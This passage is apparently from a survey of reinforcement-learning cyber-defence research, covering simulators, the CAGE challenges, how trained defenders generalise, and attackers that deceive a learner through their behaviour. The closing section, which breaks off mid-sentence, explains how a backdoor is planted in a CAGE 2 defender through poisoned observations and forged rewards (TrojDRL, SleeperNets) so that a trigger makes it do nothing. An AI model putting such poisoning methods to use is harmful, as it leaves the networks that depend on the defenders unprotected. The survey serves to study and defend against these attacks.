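| Yawning Titan (2022) | A node with a vulnerability score and a few status flags | Harden, scan, clean, reset, isolate or reconnect a node, or add a decoy | A flag for each compromise the defender has noticed | A script that acts at random within set rules | No | Operating systems, users, passwords and protocols |
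| Cyberwheel (2024) | A machine of a set type, in a subnet behind a router | Add or remove decoy hosts | One bit per host | A fixed sequence of attack stages | No | Cleaning or restoring infected hosts |

In CyberBattleSim, unlike the other shared simulators, the learner is the attacker. Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) describes an intruder that already controls one machine and spreads by exploiting vulnerabilities on that machine or another, or by connecting with stolen credentials. Each vulnerability has a precondition, a probability of success and an outcome, such as a leaked password. In one small example, an attacker that chose at random needed about 500 actions, a person needed about 50 at the first attempt, and the best solution took about 20. Microsoft kept the model abstract partly so that nobody could use a trained attacker against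 a real network.

The original CyberBattleSim could not train a defender, which limited its use for studying attacks on defenders. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) describes an extension in which both the attacker and the defender learn.

Yawning Titan, from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), goes furthest in the other direction. It trains only defenders, and its hosts have hardly any internal detail. Andrew, Spillard and colleagues (2022), in *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation*, give the rule that decides most attacks. If the attacker has skill s, above 0 and at most 1, and the node has vulnerability v, between 0 and 1, the attack succeeds with probability

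p = s² / (s + 1 − v)

An attacker of skill 0.5 therefore has a 25% chance of taking a node of vulnerability 0.5. Reducing the vulnerability to 0.1 lowers that chance only to about 18%. An attacker of skill 1 succeeds half the time even against a node with no vulnerability, so the defender can slow this attacker by reducing vulnerability but cannot stop it.

Andrew and colleagues deliberately left out operating systems, users and passwords. They thought a more detailed system such as FARLAND made basic research on algorithms harder, whereas a simple graph lets researchers try new methods quickly. The defender may see only the intrusions it has detected, so it can lack information even in this simple model.

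PrimAITE (Primary-level AI Training Environment), which came out of the same British research programme, adds back some of the detail. Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, describe it as a higher-fidelity simulator with important features of real networks, ordinary users who follow regular patterns, and more realistic attack techniques. They call Yawning Titan "reception-level", a label that, like "primary-level", fits the British school system. Dstl's *YAWNING-TITAN* (2022) refers users to PrimAITE as another environment for training defenders.

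Cyberwheel's developers built it out of frustration with CybORG, after trying to extend the CAGE 2 version. Hicks and colleagues list the six problems the developers reported: a network layout that was hard to change, inadequate attacker behaviour, no emulator, no visualisation tools, observations that scaled poorly to larger networks, and unused code. Cyberwheel has both a simulator and an emulator, and users can describe a new network in a text file. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) praises Cyberwheel for making rewards, actions and observations easy to customise.

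Nyberg and colleagues wanted to train attackers as well as defenders, but found that Cyberwheel had no interface for adding their own attacker, allowed only a fixed list of machine types and offered only one type of defensive action. It is therefore well suited to testing whether a defender copes with a new layout, but poorly suited to testing whether an attacker can learn to exploit it.

### Why one set of rules is not enough

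A shared simulator makes scores comparable, but it can also lead researchers to solve the same narrow problem. Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley raised this objection in *Network Defense is Not a Game*. The first two worked at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and Ridley at the National Security Agency.

They saw network defence as many games rather than one, because the rules depend on the attacker's methods, the service the network must provide, and the defender's actions and security goals. For example, isolating a server may be the right response if another machine can take over its work, but a serious mistake otherwise.

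They proposed that a task should be a probability distribution over environments. In their approach, a generative program, i.e. a program that makes random choices as it runs, produces the network conditions and the behaviour of users and attackers. Researchers can estimate the probabilities from real logs and traffic. If D is the distribution and Jₑ(π) is the expected return of policy π in environment e, the natural overall score is

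J(π) = E[Jₑ(π)], with e drawn from D

Training can begin with easy environments and move on to harder ones. The range of environments must still have limits, because nobody could learn or evaluate a defence against completely arbitrary behaviour.

The title overstates the point somewhat. A game that begins by randomly choosing the network and the attacker is still one game in the mathematical sense, just as Chess960 is one game with a random starting position. The argument is useful for deciding what a benchmark should vary, but somebody has to choose D, and a poor choice would again produce unrealistic rules. An average over D can also hide a rare setting in which the defender does very badly, and an intruder who knows about that setting will try to bring it about. Researchers therefore need the score for each setting as well as the average.

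### Attackers that deceive the learner

MITRE and the NSA built the FARLAND framework on these ideas. It has two kinds of Red agent. The traditional kind tries to steal a file, disrupt a service or create an unauthorised account, using techniques from ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of intruders' methods. The deceptive kind tries to make the defender perform badly or choose a particular action. Such deception is a form of poisoning during the defender's training and evasion afterwards.

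Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues thought direct tampering with logs was unrealistic, so their deceptive attacker can only act on the network and let the sensors record the results. It might send files between machines as an ordinary user would. On a machine it controls, it can also replace a program with a fake one to make a user's request fail, which increases the number of failures the defender sees.

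They divide the attacker's problem into two parts. The attacker first looks for a false impression, an observation ô, that would push the defender's policy towards actions that suit the attacker. In symbols, it wants to maximise

E[r̂₀ + γ r̂₁ + γ² r̂₂ + …]

where r̂ is the attacker's own reward, and the defender chooses its actions after seeing ô. For this part they suggest adapting the methods of Kos and Song, who had attacked game-playing agents.

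The attacker then has to find actions that will produce ô. For each possible sequence of events on the network, x, it estimates p(x | ô), the probability that x took place given that the defender saw ô, and then carries out the most likely sequence. This method turns a change in the numbers the defender observes into a series of permitted moves, but only if the attacker has a good model of how its actions appear in the defender's sensors.

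The experiments were simpler than this scheme. They used a network of ten nodes and an attacker who wanted to steal a sensitive file. The defender saw event counts for each host, and could isolate a host or move it to a new or existing decoy network. It earned more reward for trapping the intruder in a decoy network than for isolating it, and was penalised for acting against innocent machines. An episode ended when the attacker stole a real or fake file, or after 100 steps.

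Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues trained defenders with PPO, A3C and APEX-DQN, a version of Q-learning that collects experience on many machines at once. Some learned to let the attacker steal the fake file, and the best APEX-DQN run approached an average reward of 1. Others failed even without deception. PPO with a high learning rate, for example, learned a policy that let the attacker succeed most of the time.

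They then repeated the APEX-DQN experiment with an attacker that added actions resembling those of ordinary users. This time, although no one had edited its observations or rewards, the defender failed to learn a suitable policy, and the attacker stole the real file most of the time.

The result supports their claim that an intruder can interfere with learning through behaviour alone, but it is less clear why the defender failed. The defender may have learned the wrong lesson from the added actions, or those actions may have made intruders and users too similar to tell apart. Testing a defender trained without deception against the deceptive attacker would have helped to separate these explanations. They also left a full study of the two-part method for later. Although they had argued for varied environments, they used one small network and one type of theft in this demonstration.

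FARLAND's designers criticised CybORG for having no deceptive attackers and for relying on simple state machines instead of probabilistic models. Standen and colleagues accepted that FARLAND had useful extra features, including deceptive attackers, but said it focused on network traffic while CybORG modelled attacks on individual hosts. They saw the two as complementary. CybORG became the common benchmark, largely through the CAGE challenges. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (2026) still describes it as the standard and uses CAGE 4 for its tests.

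### CAGE 4: five defenders and a changing mission

CAGE 4 is much larger than the 13-host factory of CAGE 2, and it varies between episodes. Its organisers, Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, wanted to know whether a team of learned defenders could protect a network too large for a single defender (*Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*). TTCP (2024) released the scenario on 20 February 2024 and ran the competition from the end of March to 10 May.

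The setting is a military base that coordinates drone patrols. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, the scenario's documentation, divides the network as follows:

- Two deployed networks, A and B, each have a restricted zone and an operational zone. Each of these four zones has its own defender.
- The headquarters has a public access zone, an administration zone and an office network. A fifth defender protects all three.
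- A contractor's network controls the drones and has no defender. Red starts there and always keeps a foothold.

Each zone contains one to six servers and three to ten user machines, and each machine runs one to five services. The simulator draws new numbers for every episode, so the seven defended zones can have between 28 and 112 machines in total, and a defender cannot rely on a particular machine always being there.

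Every defender receives a list with space for 16 machines in each of its zones, with zeros in the unused places. The list includes two alert bits for each machine, the mission phase, which connections the firewalls block, which ones they should block, and an eight-bit message from each of the other four defenders. Under the documented layout, the list has 92 entries for a defender of one zone and 210 for the headquarters defender. The messages have no prescribed meaning, so the team has to agree on a code or learn one.

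An episode lasts 500 steps and has three phases. No mission has priority in the first phase, network A's mission has priority in the second, and network B's has priority in the third. While A's mission is active, the team loses 10 points instead of 1 for each failed piece of work or disruption by Red in A's operational zone. The firewall policy also changes during this phase, and the operational zone should have no connections to any other zone.

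Green agents work on every machine, and most of the team's losses depend on them. The team loses points when a Green agent cannot work, cannot reach a service or uses one that Red has compromised, and when Red disrupts a service. Defending the network by shutting it down therefore loses many points. The team probably cannot reach a perfect score of zero, since Red can cause a loss of 5 points in the undefended contractor network during the first phase.

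Users also make the alerts harder to interpret, because each user action has a 1% chance of setting off a false alert. If every permitted number of machines is equally likely, the defended zones hold about 70 machines on average, and their users could produce up to 350 false alerts in one episode. Users can also let Red in by opening a phishing email or visiting a compromised service, so blocking the contractor network is not enough to keep intruders out.

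### Slow actions and a scripted attacker

Every action takes one step in CAGE 2, but many take longer in CAGE 4, where an agent cannot cancel an action once it has begun.

| Red's action | Steps | Blue's action | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast service scan, 75% chance of an alert | 1 | Block or allow traffic | 1 |
| Quiet service scan, 25% chance of an alert | 3 | Analyse a host | 2 |
| Exploit a service | 4 | Start a decoy | 2 |
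| Escalate privileges | 2 | Remove | 3 |
| Disrupt a service (Impact) | 2 | Restore | 5 |

These times affect which responses make sense. Removing an intruder takes one step longer than escalating to root access. If Remove works only against user-level access, as it does in CAGE 2, a defender who waits for the exploit to finish may be too late. Restoring the machine takes five steps, during which its user cannot work. That could lose the team as much as 50 points in an operational zone with an active mission, compared with 5 in the first phase, so the best response to an alert can depend on when it arrives.

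Slow actions can also mislead learning algorithms. Dudman and Bull found that the simulator silently replaces any new order to a busy defender with Sleep. The learning algorithm still records the original order, so it may credit an action that never happened with the reward that followed. They dealt with this by sending the defender no new observations until it had finished its current action.

All five defenders receive the same reward, which also makes learning harder. The defender of network B may do everything right and still receive a large penalty for a failure in network A. For training, Dudman and Bull replaced the shared reward with a separate one for each defender, based on the condition of its own zones.

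The standard opponent is called FiniteStateRedAgent. Each zone can have one Red agent, which may control several machines there. For each machine, the agent keeps a state that records how far the attack has progressed, such as whether it has only found the machine, scanned its services, or gained user-level or root access. The state determines which actions are possible, and the agent picks one at random according to fixed transition probabilities. A successful exploit moves the machine to a state that allows privilege escalation. If Blue restores the machine, Red has to start its attack on it again.

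Red can also use a two-step probe to check whether a host is a decoy running fake services, but the probe misses half of the decoys and wrongly flags 10% of genuine hosts.

FiniteStateRedAgent's random choices make it less predictable than B-line, which always takes the shortest route, but their probabilities stay the same whatever Blue does. If a defender leaves one zone exposed every time the mission changes, the attacker may find the opening by chance, but it will not learn to wait for it. The defender, however, can adapt to the attacker's habits. Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley wanted to vary both the network and the attacker, but the official evaluation uses 100 random networks and only this one attacker. Later audits also found defects in the CAGE 4 program.

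### Speed against detail

More detailed environments take more computing time, which matters because reinforcement learning needs a great many steps. In FARLAND, a simulated episode took between a fraction of a second and a few minutes, depending on network size and other settings. An emulated episode took about ten minutes with ten nodes and could take more than two hours with 100 or more.

A simulator can be slow. In the example run on TTCP's website, two episodes of CAGE 4 take 93 seconds, or about 11 steps per second. Hardly any of that time can be due to neural networks, because the example uses placeholder defenders. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis's training runs on a smaller scenario lasted 2.5 million steps. At the speed of the CAGE 4 example, that many steps would take 65 hours on a single copy of the network.

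CAGE 2 kept files and processes that only a real machine would need, which slowed training and made errors harder to find. Emerson and colleagues traced part of this problem to the hope of using an emulator one day. MiniCAGE, their rewrite, stores the network as arrays of numbers and updates many copies at once. It ran about 15 times as fast as the original in the smallest of their four tests and about 950 times as fast with 100 copies in parallel on one processor. *NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) takes a similar approach in a newer simulator, where a reduced version of the environment reaches 250,000 steps per second across 4,096 copies. Jankowski intends the reduced version as a fast substitute during development, alongside the full one.

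To check that the fast copy behaves like the original, Emerson and colleagues ran six pairings of scripted defenders and attackers in both programs, with 500 episodes of 100 steps for each. The average returns correlated at 1.00 and differed by no more than the standard error. This is good evidence that the programs match for those six pairings, but a trained agent may find situations that no scripted agent reaches.

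The close match is also puzzling, because Bates and colleagues say that MiniCAGE eliminates the serious bugs Emerson and colleagues had found in the original. Besides the faults in rewards and alerts, one type of decoy could not be removed from a host, and some exploits failed on hosts where they should have worked. If MiniCAGE does eliminate the bugs, and if the comparison used the uncorrected program, the bugs cannot have had much effect on the results of the six pairings.

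Such bugs matter more for a learned defender than for a scripted one, because the learned defender adapts to them. If some exploits never trigger a penalty, training gives Blue no immediate reason to stop them. An attacker who favours those exploits would face a defender that has learned to ignore them, and the score would not reveal the problem because the same bug affects it.

MiniCAGE also changes Blue's actions and observations. Emerson and colleagues merged each host's decoy actions into one, which automatically starts the strongest decoy available. This would reduce the total number of actions from 145 to 54 if the others stayed the same. They also added information about scans and existing decoys to the observation. Bates and colleagues nevertheless describe MiniCAGE's observations and actions as exactly those of CAGE 2. A defender trained with the merged actions has less to learn,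 and its score is not directly comparable with that of a defender that had to choose the decoys itself.

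## Competition winners on unfamiliar networks and attackers, 2022 to 2025

Eighteen defenders entered the 2022 CAGE 2 competition, and the best seemed to have nearly solved it. A defender's final score was the sum of its average returns against each scripted attacker at each of the three episode lengths. A defender that did nothing scored −3,112, the organisers' own PPO agent scored −95, and the winning team, CardiffUniv, scored −54.57. Wolk and colleagues, who came second, report that the next four entries finished within three points of the winner.

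Wolk and colleagues also trained a privileged defender that saw alerts without errors and knew which attacker it faced. It scored −54.73, so the winner did as well without either advantage. The comparison slightly favours the winner, because the privileged defender used mostly default training settings. Two of Wolk and colleagues' ordinary entries beat the privileged defender against B-line, the attacker that takes a fixed route to the operational server. Wolk and colleagues explain that a defender needs accurate alerts less when it can anticipate the attacker's next move.

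### Four kinds of entry

Kiely and colleagues sorted the entries into four classes. Single-agent entries used one policy throughout. Hierarchical entries had several policies, each trained against a particular attacker, and a selector that identified the attacker and switched to the matching policy. Ensembles gave each observation to several policies and took the action that most of them selected. The only entry without a neural network used tree search, which simulates possible futures before each move. It scored lowest and was so slow that the organisers could run only two episodes of each trial.

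Hierarchical entries did best on the whole, followed by ensembles. Kiely and colleagues attribute this to the compromise a single policy has to make. A policy trained against one attacker does badly against the other, and one trained against both is weaker against each than a specialist would be. The competition suited specialists particularly well because it had only two active attackers and a selector could tell them apart within a few steps. According to *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence*, the winner's designers also used expert knowledge to reduce the number of actions the policy had to choose between.

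One hierarchical entry finished only fourteenth, averaging about −58 against the Meander attacker over 100 steps, while the winner averaged about −17. Its placing and scores match those of an agent by Wolk and colleagues, which used one policy to choose the action and another to choose the machine. Neither policy specialised in a particular attacker, which suggests that specialisation mattered more than hierarchy.

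Ensembles gain from combining policies with different strengths. Wolk and colleagues' best entry, Multi-Ensemble, combined 37 models in five groups. It took about 28 milliseconds per decision, roughly 100 times as long as a single policy but fast enough for the task. It scored better than the winner against the B-line attacker and worse against Meander.

Agents with almost equal scores behaved very differently, so a score reveals little about how a defender works or what would make it fail. The winner relied on analysing machines and removing the intruder before it could gain root access. The second- and third-placed agents set up many decoys, one using four types and the other six. The winner used a larger share of decoys in short episodes. Multi-Ensemble used mainly one type of decoy against B-line, but a wide range of decoys and more restorations against Meander.

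### "Beyond CAGE": the same machines under different names

Wolk and colleagues tested their six entries, without retraining them, on three altered versions of the CAGE 2 network. They ran 500 episodes of each combination of defender, attacker and episode length.

In one version they swapped the identities of four user machines, including their operating systems, and changed the order in which the attacker discovers the next machines. In another they swapped only two enterprise servers. Both of these networks have the same structure as the original, so a defender trained on them from the start should do as well as before. The third version kept every machine as it was but added routes. Two of the user machines had originally led to one enterprise server and two to another, but now all four led to both.

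They also wrote a new attacker, RandomMeander. The ordinary Meander keeps a list of the machines it has exploited and does not attack them again, even if Blue has since evicted it. RandomMeander may attack any machine it has discovered, so it wastes moves on machines it already controls, but it can also retake those it has lost.

The table gives average returns over 100 steps. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is against B-line and the second against Meander.

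| Defender | Original network | User machines exchanged | Servers exchanged | Routes added | RandomMeander, original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Ensemble | −11.5 / −19.5 | −54.5 / −27.6 | −56.3 / −45.1 | −19.4 / −19.3 | −26.8 |
| Ensemble (seven policies) | −12.1 / −19.8 | −56.9 / −28.0 | −63.2 / −46.2 | −20.8 / −19.5 | −26.3 |
| Transfer Learning (one policy, trained on a series of set-ups) | −19.8 / −18.2 | −50.6 / −22.8 | −38.7 / −38.2 | −29.8 / −18.3 | −24.7 |
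| Transfer Learning with action embedding | −17.7 / −24.3 | −61.5 / −36.8 | −55.9 / −51.9 | −34.7 / −25.5 | −27.0 |
| Tuned PPO (one policy) | −17.0 / −22.8 | −27.3 / −23.4 | −54.1 / −39.3 | −16.7 / −23.1 | −37.5 |
| HPPO (one policy for the action, one for the machine) | −17.7 / −57.9 | −55.2 / −55.6 | −76.3 / −84.7 | −16.8 / −57.2 | −42.1 |

Swapping two servers made Multi-Ensemble lose almost five times as many points against B-line, although the network was no harder to defend. The defenders had learned which decoy suited each server, so after the swap they probably kept starting the wrong decoys.

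The ranking also changed. Both ensembles led on the original network but lost a larger share of their score than any other entry when the servers were exchanged. Tuned PPO held up best when the user machines changed places, which Wolk and colleagues tentatively attribute to the way it explored during training. The added routes lowered scores much less, and only against B-line, because Meander takes over every user machine before moving on anyway. Wolk and colleagues consider added routes the most realistic of the three changes, since an organisation usually knows what its machines run but may not know every path between them.

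RandomMeander is a weaker attacker than Meander. A defender that does nothing loses 794 points to RandomMeander and 972 to Meander, and a simple rule that only restores machines also does better against RandomMeander. Yet five of the six learned defenders lost between 11% and 65% more points to it, and only HPPO lost fewer. Wolk and colleagues think the five probably did worse because RandomMeander tries to retake machines it has lost, which no attacker had done during training.

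These losses are large in relative terms, but the learned defenders still did far better than the restoring rule, which loses about 184 points against B-line and 193 against Meander on the original network. The rule scored within a few per cent of its usual result on all three altered networks because it does not rely on anything learned about particular machines.

Hammar and colleagues found a much larger drop in a harsher test, in which they rearranged the user and enterprise subnets at random before every episode. They ran the competition winner against B-line for 100 steps, and its average return fell from −13.69 to −429, well below what the restoring rule achieves on the original network. The result comes from only three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 167, but a drop this large is hard to attribute to chance.

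### From synthetic to realistic networks in Yawning Titan

Acuto, Maskell and D. (2023), in *Defending the unknown*, reached a more optimistic conclusion in the simpler simulator Yawning Titan. They trained defenders on synthetic networks and tested them, without retraining, on parts of an existing computer network. Each synthetic network had the same number of nodes as the network it was paired with, because a policy's list of actions fits only one network size. The pairs otherwise differed greatly. The 22-node synthetic network had 113 connections, while its realistic counterpart had 21.

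The defender used a different learning algorithm for each network size. With 22 nodes it used A2C, a version of A3C whose parallel copies update the policy together rather than independently, and scored almost twice as well on its training network as on the realistic one. With 60 nodes it used DQN, which learns action values much as DDQN does, and its average return fell from about −300 on the training network to about −1,000 on the realistic one. With 55 nodes it used PPO, and its average return improved from about −4,500 to about −1,500, though on the training network it had scored barely better than a defender acting at random.

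Acuto and colleagues describe this as a minimal loss of performance, which is hard to reconcile with the DQN result, where the losses more than tripled. The defenders beat random action on the realistic networks, so some of what they had learned carried over. It is unclear how much, because a sparse network gives an intruder fewer routes, and the scores on the two networks may not be comparable. Training a defender on each realistic network would have shown what score was possible there.

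In the same study, isolating or compromising some nodes in advance made little difference, but changing the attacker's skill had a large effect.

### Policies without a fixed list of hosts

The failures reported in "Beyond CAGE" come partly from the fixed list of hosts in the observation, which also cannot represent a machine that joins later. Several groups therefore replaced the list with a graph, with machines as nodes and their connections as edges. KEEP, one of the two CAGE 4 defenders that later studies use as a reference, takes this approach.

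King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, explain how such a policy works. Each host begins with a list of features. A graph neural network then updates the description hᵢ of every host i by combining it with those of its neighbours:

hᵢ′ = σ(W · average of hⱼ + b), where j runs over host i and its neighbours

The weights W and b are the same for every host, and σ is a simple non-linear function. After two rounds, a host's description also reflects the condition of hosts up to two connections away. The policy then uses one shared formula to turn each description into a score for every action on that host, and converts all the scores into probabilities. An extra host adds another row of scores. The policy can also score actions on a connection, such as blocking it, by combining the descriptions of its two ends.

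This basic design cannot take account of a crisis more than two connections away, so King and colleagues add a summary of the whole network to each host's description. They use an average or a maximum for the summary because a sum grows with the network and can mislead a policy trained on a smaller one.

Renumbering the machines cannot affect a graph policy's performance. King and colleagues point out that the same change can make a conventional policy perform no better than random action. But a graph policy can distinguish two servers only if their features differ. To choose the right decoy after Wolk and colleagues' server swap, it would need to observe the operating system or something related to it, such as the open ports.

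King and colleagues tested their policies in Yawning Titan, CAGE 2 and CAGE 4. They report scores more than four times better than those of earlier methods in one simulated environment, with little change as the number of hosts varied. They also report that their policies outperformed all earlier ones on altered networks and against new attackers. In their threat model, the attacker tries to compromise as many hosts as possible rather than find the weak points of one policy.

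*An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* uses a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour instead of averaging them equally:

hᵢ′ = αᵢᵢ W₁ hᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W₂ hⱼ

The weights α add up to 1 for each host and depend on the two machines, the connection between them and Blue's previous action. A host's features are its subnet, its number of open ports and whether it contains malicious files. The researchers trained this agent on the CAGE 2 network, then added or removed user machines and compared it with agents trained separately for each new size. *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* had made a similar comparison the year before. Comparing agents on the same network is a better test than comparing scores on two networks, because it helps show whether a low score comes from a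 poor defender or a difficult network.

The transferred agent's median return was close to that of the local agents, but its worst episodes were worse than theirs. The very poor returns in these experiments come mainly from episodes in which Red disrupts the operational server. The agent also kept working when the simulator produced connections that were not in the expected layout. All these tests were against Meander alone, in 30-step episodes, with the division into subnets unchanged.

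Dudman and Bull's TERLA (Topological Extensions for Reinforcement Learning Agents) goes further in removing individual hosts from the decision. Its graph network condenses a whole network segment into 70 numbers, whatever the segment's size. The policy then chooses one of only five actions:

- do nothing
- look for malware on the least compromised host
- remove the intruder from the most compromised host
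- restore the most compromised host
- start a decoy on the most compromised host

A fixed rule then picks the host. A machine with alerts for both a malicious process and a malicious connection counts as the most compromised, followed by one with only a process alert and then one with only a connection alert.

In CAGE 4, a team of five separately trained TERLA agents averaged −2,773, about the same as ordinary PPO agents at −2,825. A single TERLA agent, copied to all five positions, did better at −2,048, probably because it had learned from all five segments. TERLA agents acted only 6% to 7% of the time, compared with about a third for PPO. The fixed targeting rule seems essential, since PPO agents with TERLA's other training aids but not this rule averaged −6,300, hardly better than the −6,650 of a team that did nothing.

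In the experiment, one policy defended segments of different sizes, including the headquarters with its three zones. But the agent had trained on all of those segments, and it faced no new attacker. TERLA also adds up the host descriptions, which King and colleagues avoided doing. It normalises the result, but it is unclear whether that would be enough on a much larger network.

### H-MARL: splitting the job into smaller ones

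A CAGE 4 defender may have more than 200 possible actions, and its basic observation reports only new alerts. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with H-MARL, which gives each defender a master policy and several sub-policies. The master policy chooses the type of task, such as investigating or recovering, and the matching sub-policy chooses the action and the host.

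H-MARL's defenders also had a memory for unresolved alerts and could see additional signs of compromise, such as malicious files and contact with decoys. In a test with ordinary PPO agents, the memory improved the reward by 12%, information about malicious files by a further 42% and information about decoy contacts by 11%. Part of H-MARL's advantage over other published defenders may therefore come from better information rather than from its structure.

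H-MARL Expert, the version with the best results, learns only its sub-policies. Its master policy follows a rule, which is to recover a host if it shows signs of compromise and otherwise investigate. H-MARL Meta keeps Expert's sub-policies fixed and learns the master policy.

Singh and colleagues trained defenders on 30 versions of the CAGE 4 network and evaluated them in 100 randomised episodes. The study used four scripted attackers: the default, one that always scans quietly, one that always scans fast, and one that concentrates on disrupting the critical service.

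| Defender | Default | Quiet | Fast | Disruptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-MARL Expert | −129.5 | −99.5 | −118.2 | −173.2 |
| H-MARL Meta | −181.6 | −184.8 | −207.7 | −278.8 |
| Ordinary PPO, same observations | −179.8 | −165.8 | −227.9 | −247.2 |

H-MARL Expert did best against the quiet attacker, whose slow scans left less time for exploits. It won every comparison, but this is weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems. Singh and colleagues compare defenders they adapted to a new attacker with defenders trained against that attacker from scratch, so the defenders in the table had probably already trained against the attackers they faced. To adapt a defender, they could reuse the recovery sub-policy unchanged and needed to retrain the investigation sub-policy only briefly.

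The hand-written rule also has limits. When Singh and colleagues added a sub-policy for blocking traffic, no simple rule could determine when blocking was worthwhile, so they had the rule-based master choose to block at random a quarter of the time when there was no sign of compromise. Training became unstable, and the learned master did better.

As in CAGE 2, agents with similar scores behaved differently. H-MARL Meta and ordinary PPO had almost the same average return against the default attacker, but the PPO team made about 28 needless recoveries and 10 useful ones per episode, while H-MARL Meta made about 4 needless and 6 useful. Scores are even harder to compare across papers. Ordinary PPO averages −180 here and −2,825 in Dudman and Bull's experiments. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* examines the uncertainty in the reference defenders' scores.

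### Detecting unfamiliar situations

A different response is to keep the trained policy and add an out-of-distribution detector, which estimates how likely an observation would have been during training. If the estimate falls below a threshold, a person or a cautious fixed rule takes over.

The experiments in "Beyond CAGE" suggest that such a detector would have to track how observations follow one another and how they change in response to Blue's actions. After the exchange of servers, each alert would look normal on its own, and only the failure of a trusted decoy would be unusual. RandomMeander's return to a cleaned machine would also stand out only in a sequence of observations. An intruder could still avoid detection by keeping to familiar behaviour that the policy handles badly, and a detector with too sensitive a threshold would hand over control whenever the network changed harmlessly.

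### Planning and fixed rules as rivals

Hammar and colleagues asked whether a defender needs to learn a policy at all. Tree search had come last in the competition, but their version, called C-POMCP, matched the winner. At each step it does three things:

1. It keeps a large set of guesses about the true state of the network. It moves each guess forward using a model of CAGE 2 and favours those that best explain the latest alerts.
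2. It builds a tree of possible futures, leaving out actions that its causal model marks as pointless, such as starting a decoy that is already running or cleaning a machine it believes to be clean.
3. It simulates many of these futures and chooses the action with the best average result.

To decide which branch to explore next, the search picks the one with the highest value of

Ĵ(h) + c √(ln N(parent) / N(h))

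where Ĵ(h) is the average return found so far after history h, N counts visits, and c controls how much the search favours branches it has rarely tried.

With 30 seconds of search per move, C-POMCP averaged −13.32 against B-line over 100 steps, compared with −13.69 for the competition winner, and −16.05 against Meander, compared with −17.16. Not all of its advantages over the winner were statistically significant. Leaving out pointless actions made the search tree 90% to 95% smaller, and without this step C-POMCP averaged −29.51 against B-line. C-POMCP needs no training. The winner needed about 2,000 minutes of training, but its trained policy then chooses each action in a ten-thousandth of a second.

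Hammar and colleagues also report that C-POMCP was unaffected by the random rearrangements that reduced the winner's score to −429. A planner that receives an up-to-date model should adapt. However, the figures for both versions of the tree search, including the standard deviations, are identical to those for the fixed network. New random runs would be very unlikely to produce identical figures, so these may not come from a separate experiment.

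The more basic reservation is that C-POMCP relies on a model of both the network's and the attacker's behaviour, which Hammar and colleagues built from CAGE 2's source code. The planner avoids learning the wrong facts about particular machines because it is given the right ones, but defenders do not have a real intruder's source code. The proof that C-POMCP finds the best strategy also assumes unlimited search time and an exact method of removing pointless actions, which is too slow to use in practice.

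Hand-written rules competed better with learned policies in CAGE 4 than in CAGE 2. Dudman and Bull note that the best competition entries either used such rules or tracked earlier observations and actions across a team of learned agents. King and colleagues describe their policy as the best-performing one that does not use hand-written rules, which implies that a policy with such rules scored higher. H-MARL Expert's one-line rule also beat a learned master policy by 52 points against the default attacker.

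CAGE 4 favours simple rules in some respects. The number of machines changes from episode to episode, so an agent gains less from memorising them, while a rule such as "recover any host with malicious files" applies to every machine. Rules are also easier to inspect. But an intruder can learn a fixed rule as easily as a fixed policy, so a rule that beats a scripted attacker is not necessarily safe.

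### Random changes and chosen ones

The tests in "Beyond CAGE" altered the network without regard to any defender's weaknesses. An opponent would choose the most harmful alteration, which can change which defender looks better. Over 100 steps against B-line, Multi-Ensemble averages −43.4 across the three altered networks and Tuned PPO averages −32.7. If an opponent could choose among these networks, it would pick the one with the servers exchanged against either defender. The scores would then be −56.3 and −54.1, reducing Tuned PPO's lead from 10.7 points to 2.2.

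An intruder can always choose its own behaviour, even though it can seldom rearrange the network. H-MARL Expert averages about −130 across its four scripted attackers, but an opponent free to choose among them would use the disruptive one and lower the score to −173. An opponent that can learn would not be limited to those four scripts. RandomMeander did more damage than Meander to most of the learned defenders, although nobody had designed it to exploit them, and Wolk and colleagues took this to suggest that more effective strategies might exist. Singh and colleagues left attackers that adapt to the defender for future work. Other researchers later used attack programs written by language models against both KEEP and H-MARL.

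## Tampering with training data and messages, 2024 to 2026

The defenders in the tests above all learned from accurate records of their training. Han and colleagues showed in 2018 that false records can ruin a defender, but nobody is likely to deploy one that performs badly. A backdoor avoids this problem because the defender performs normally until it observes the trigger.

Rathbun and colleagues planted a backdoor of this kind in a CAGE 2 defender. It was meant to make the defender choose Sleep, an action that does nothing, whenever the trigger was present. If an intruder could keep the trigger on, the network might be almost undefended.

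The trigger was an extra bit at the end of the observation, set to 1 in poisoned steps and 0 in all others. The researchers chose this artificial signal so that no ordinary observation could look like a triggered one, which let them compare poisoning methods without the choice of trigger affecting the results. An intruder could not use it, because no network activity would switch it on. A usable trigger would have to be a combination of alerts that an intruder can cause but ordinary users almost never cause. The experiment does not show how much harder it would be to plant a backdoor with such a trigger.

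### Why the older attacks need extreme rewards

The two older attacks in the comparison work by forging rewards. In TrojDRL, which Kiourti and colleagues introduced in 2019, the attacker inserts the trigger into some of the agent's observations. The attacker then sets the reward for those steps to +c if the agent took the target action and to −c if it did not.

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, proved that no fixed c works everywhere. If c is too small, the agent gives up the bonus because another action leads to a better future. If c is large, the agent may take a slow route to its goal just to collect more bonuses on the way, and its normal performance suffers. Their own attack, also called SleeperNets, calculates a different reward for each poisoned step:

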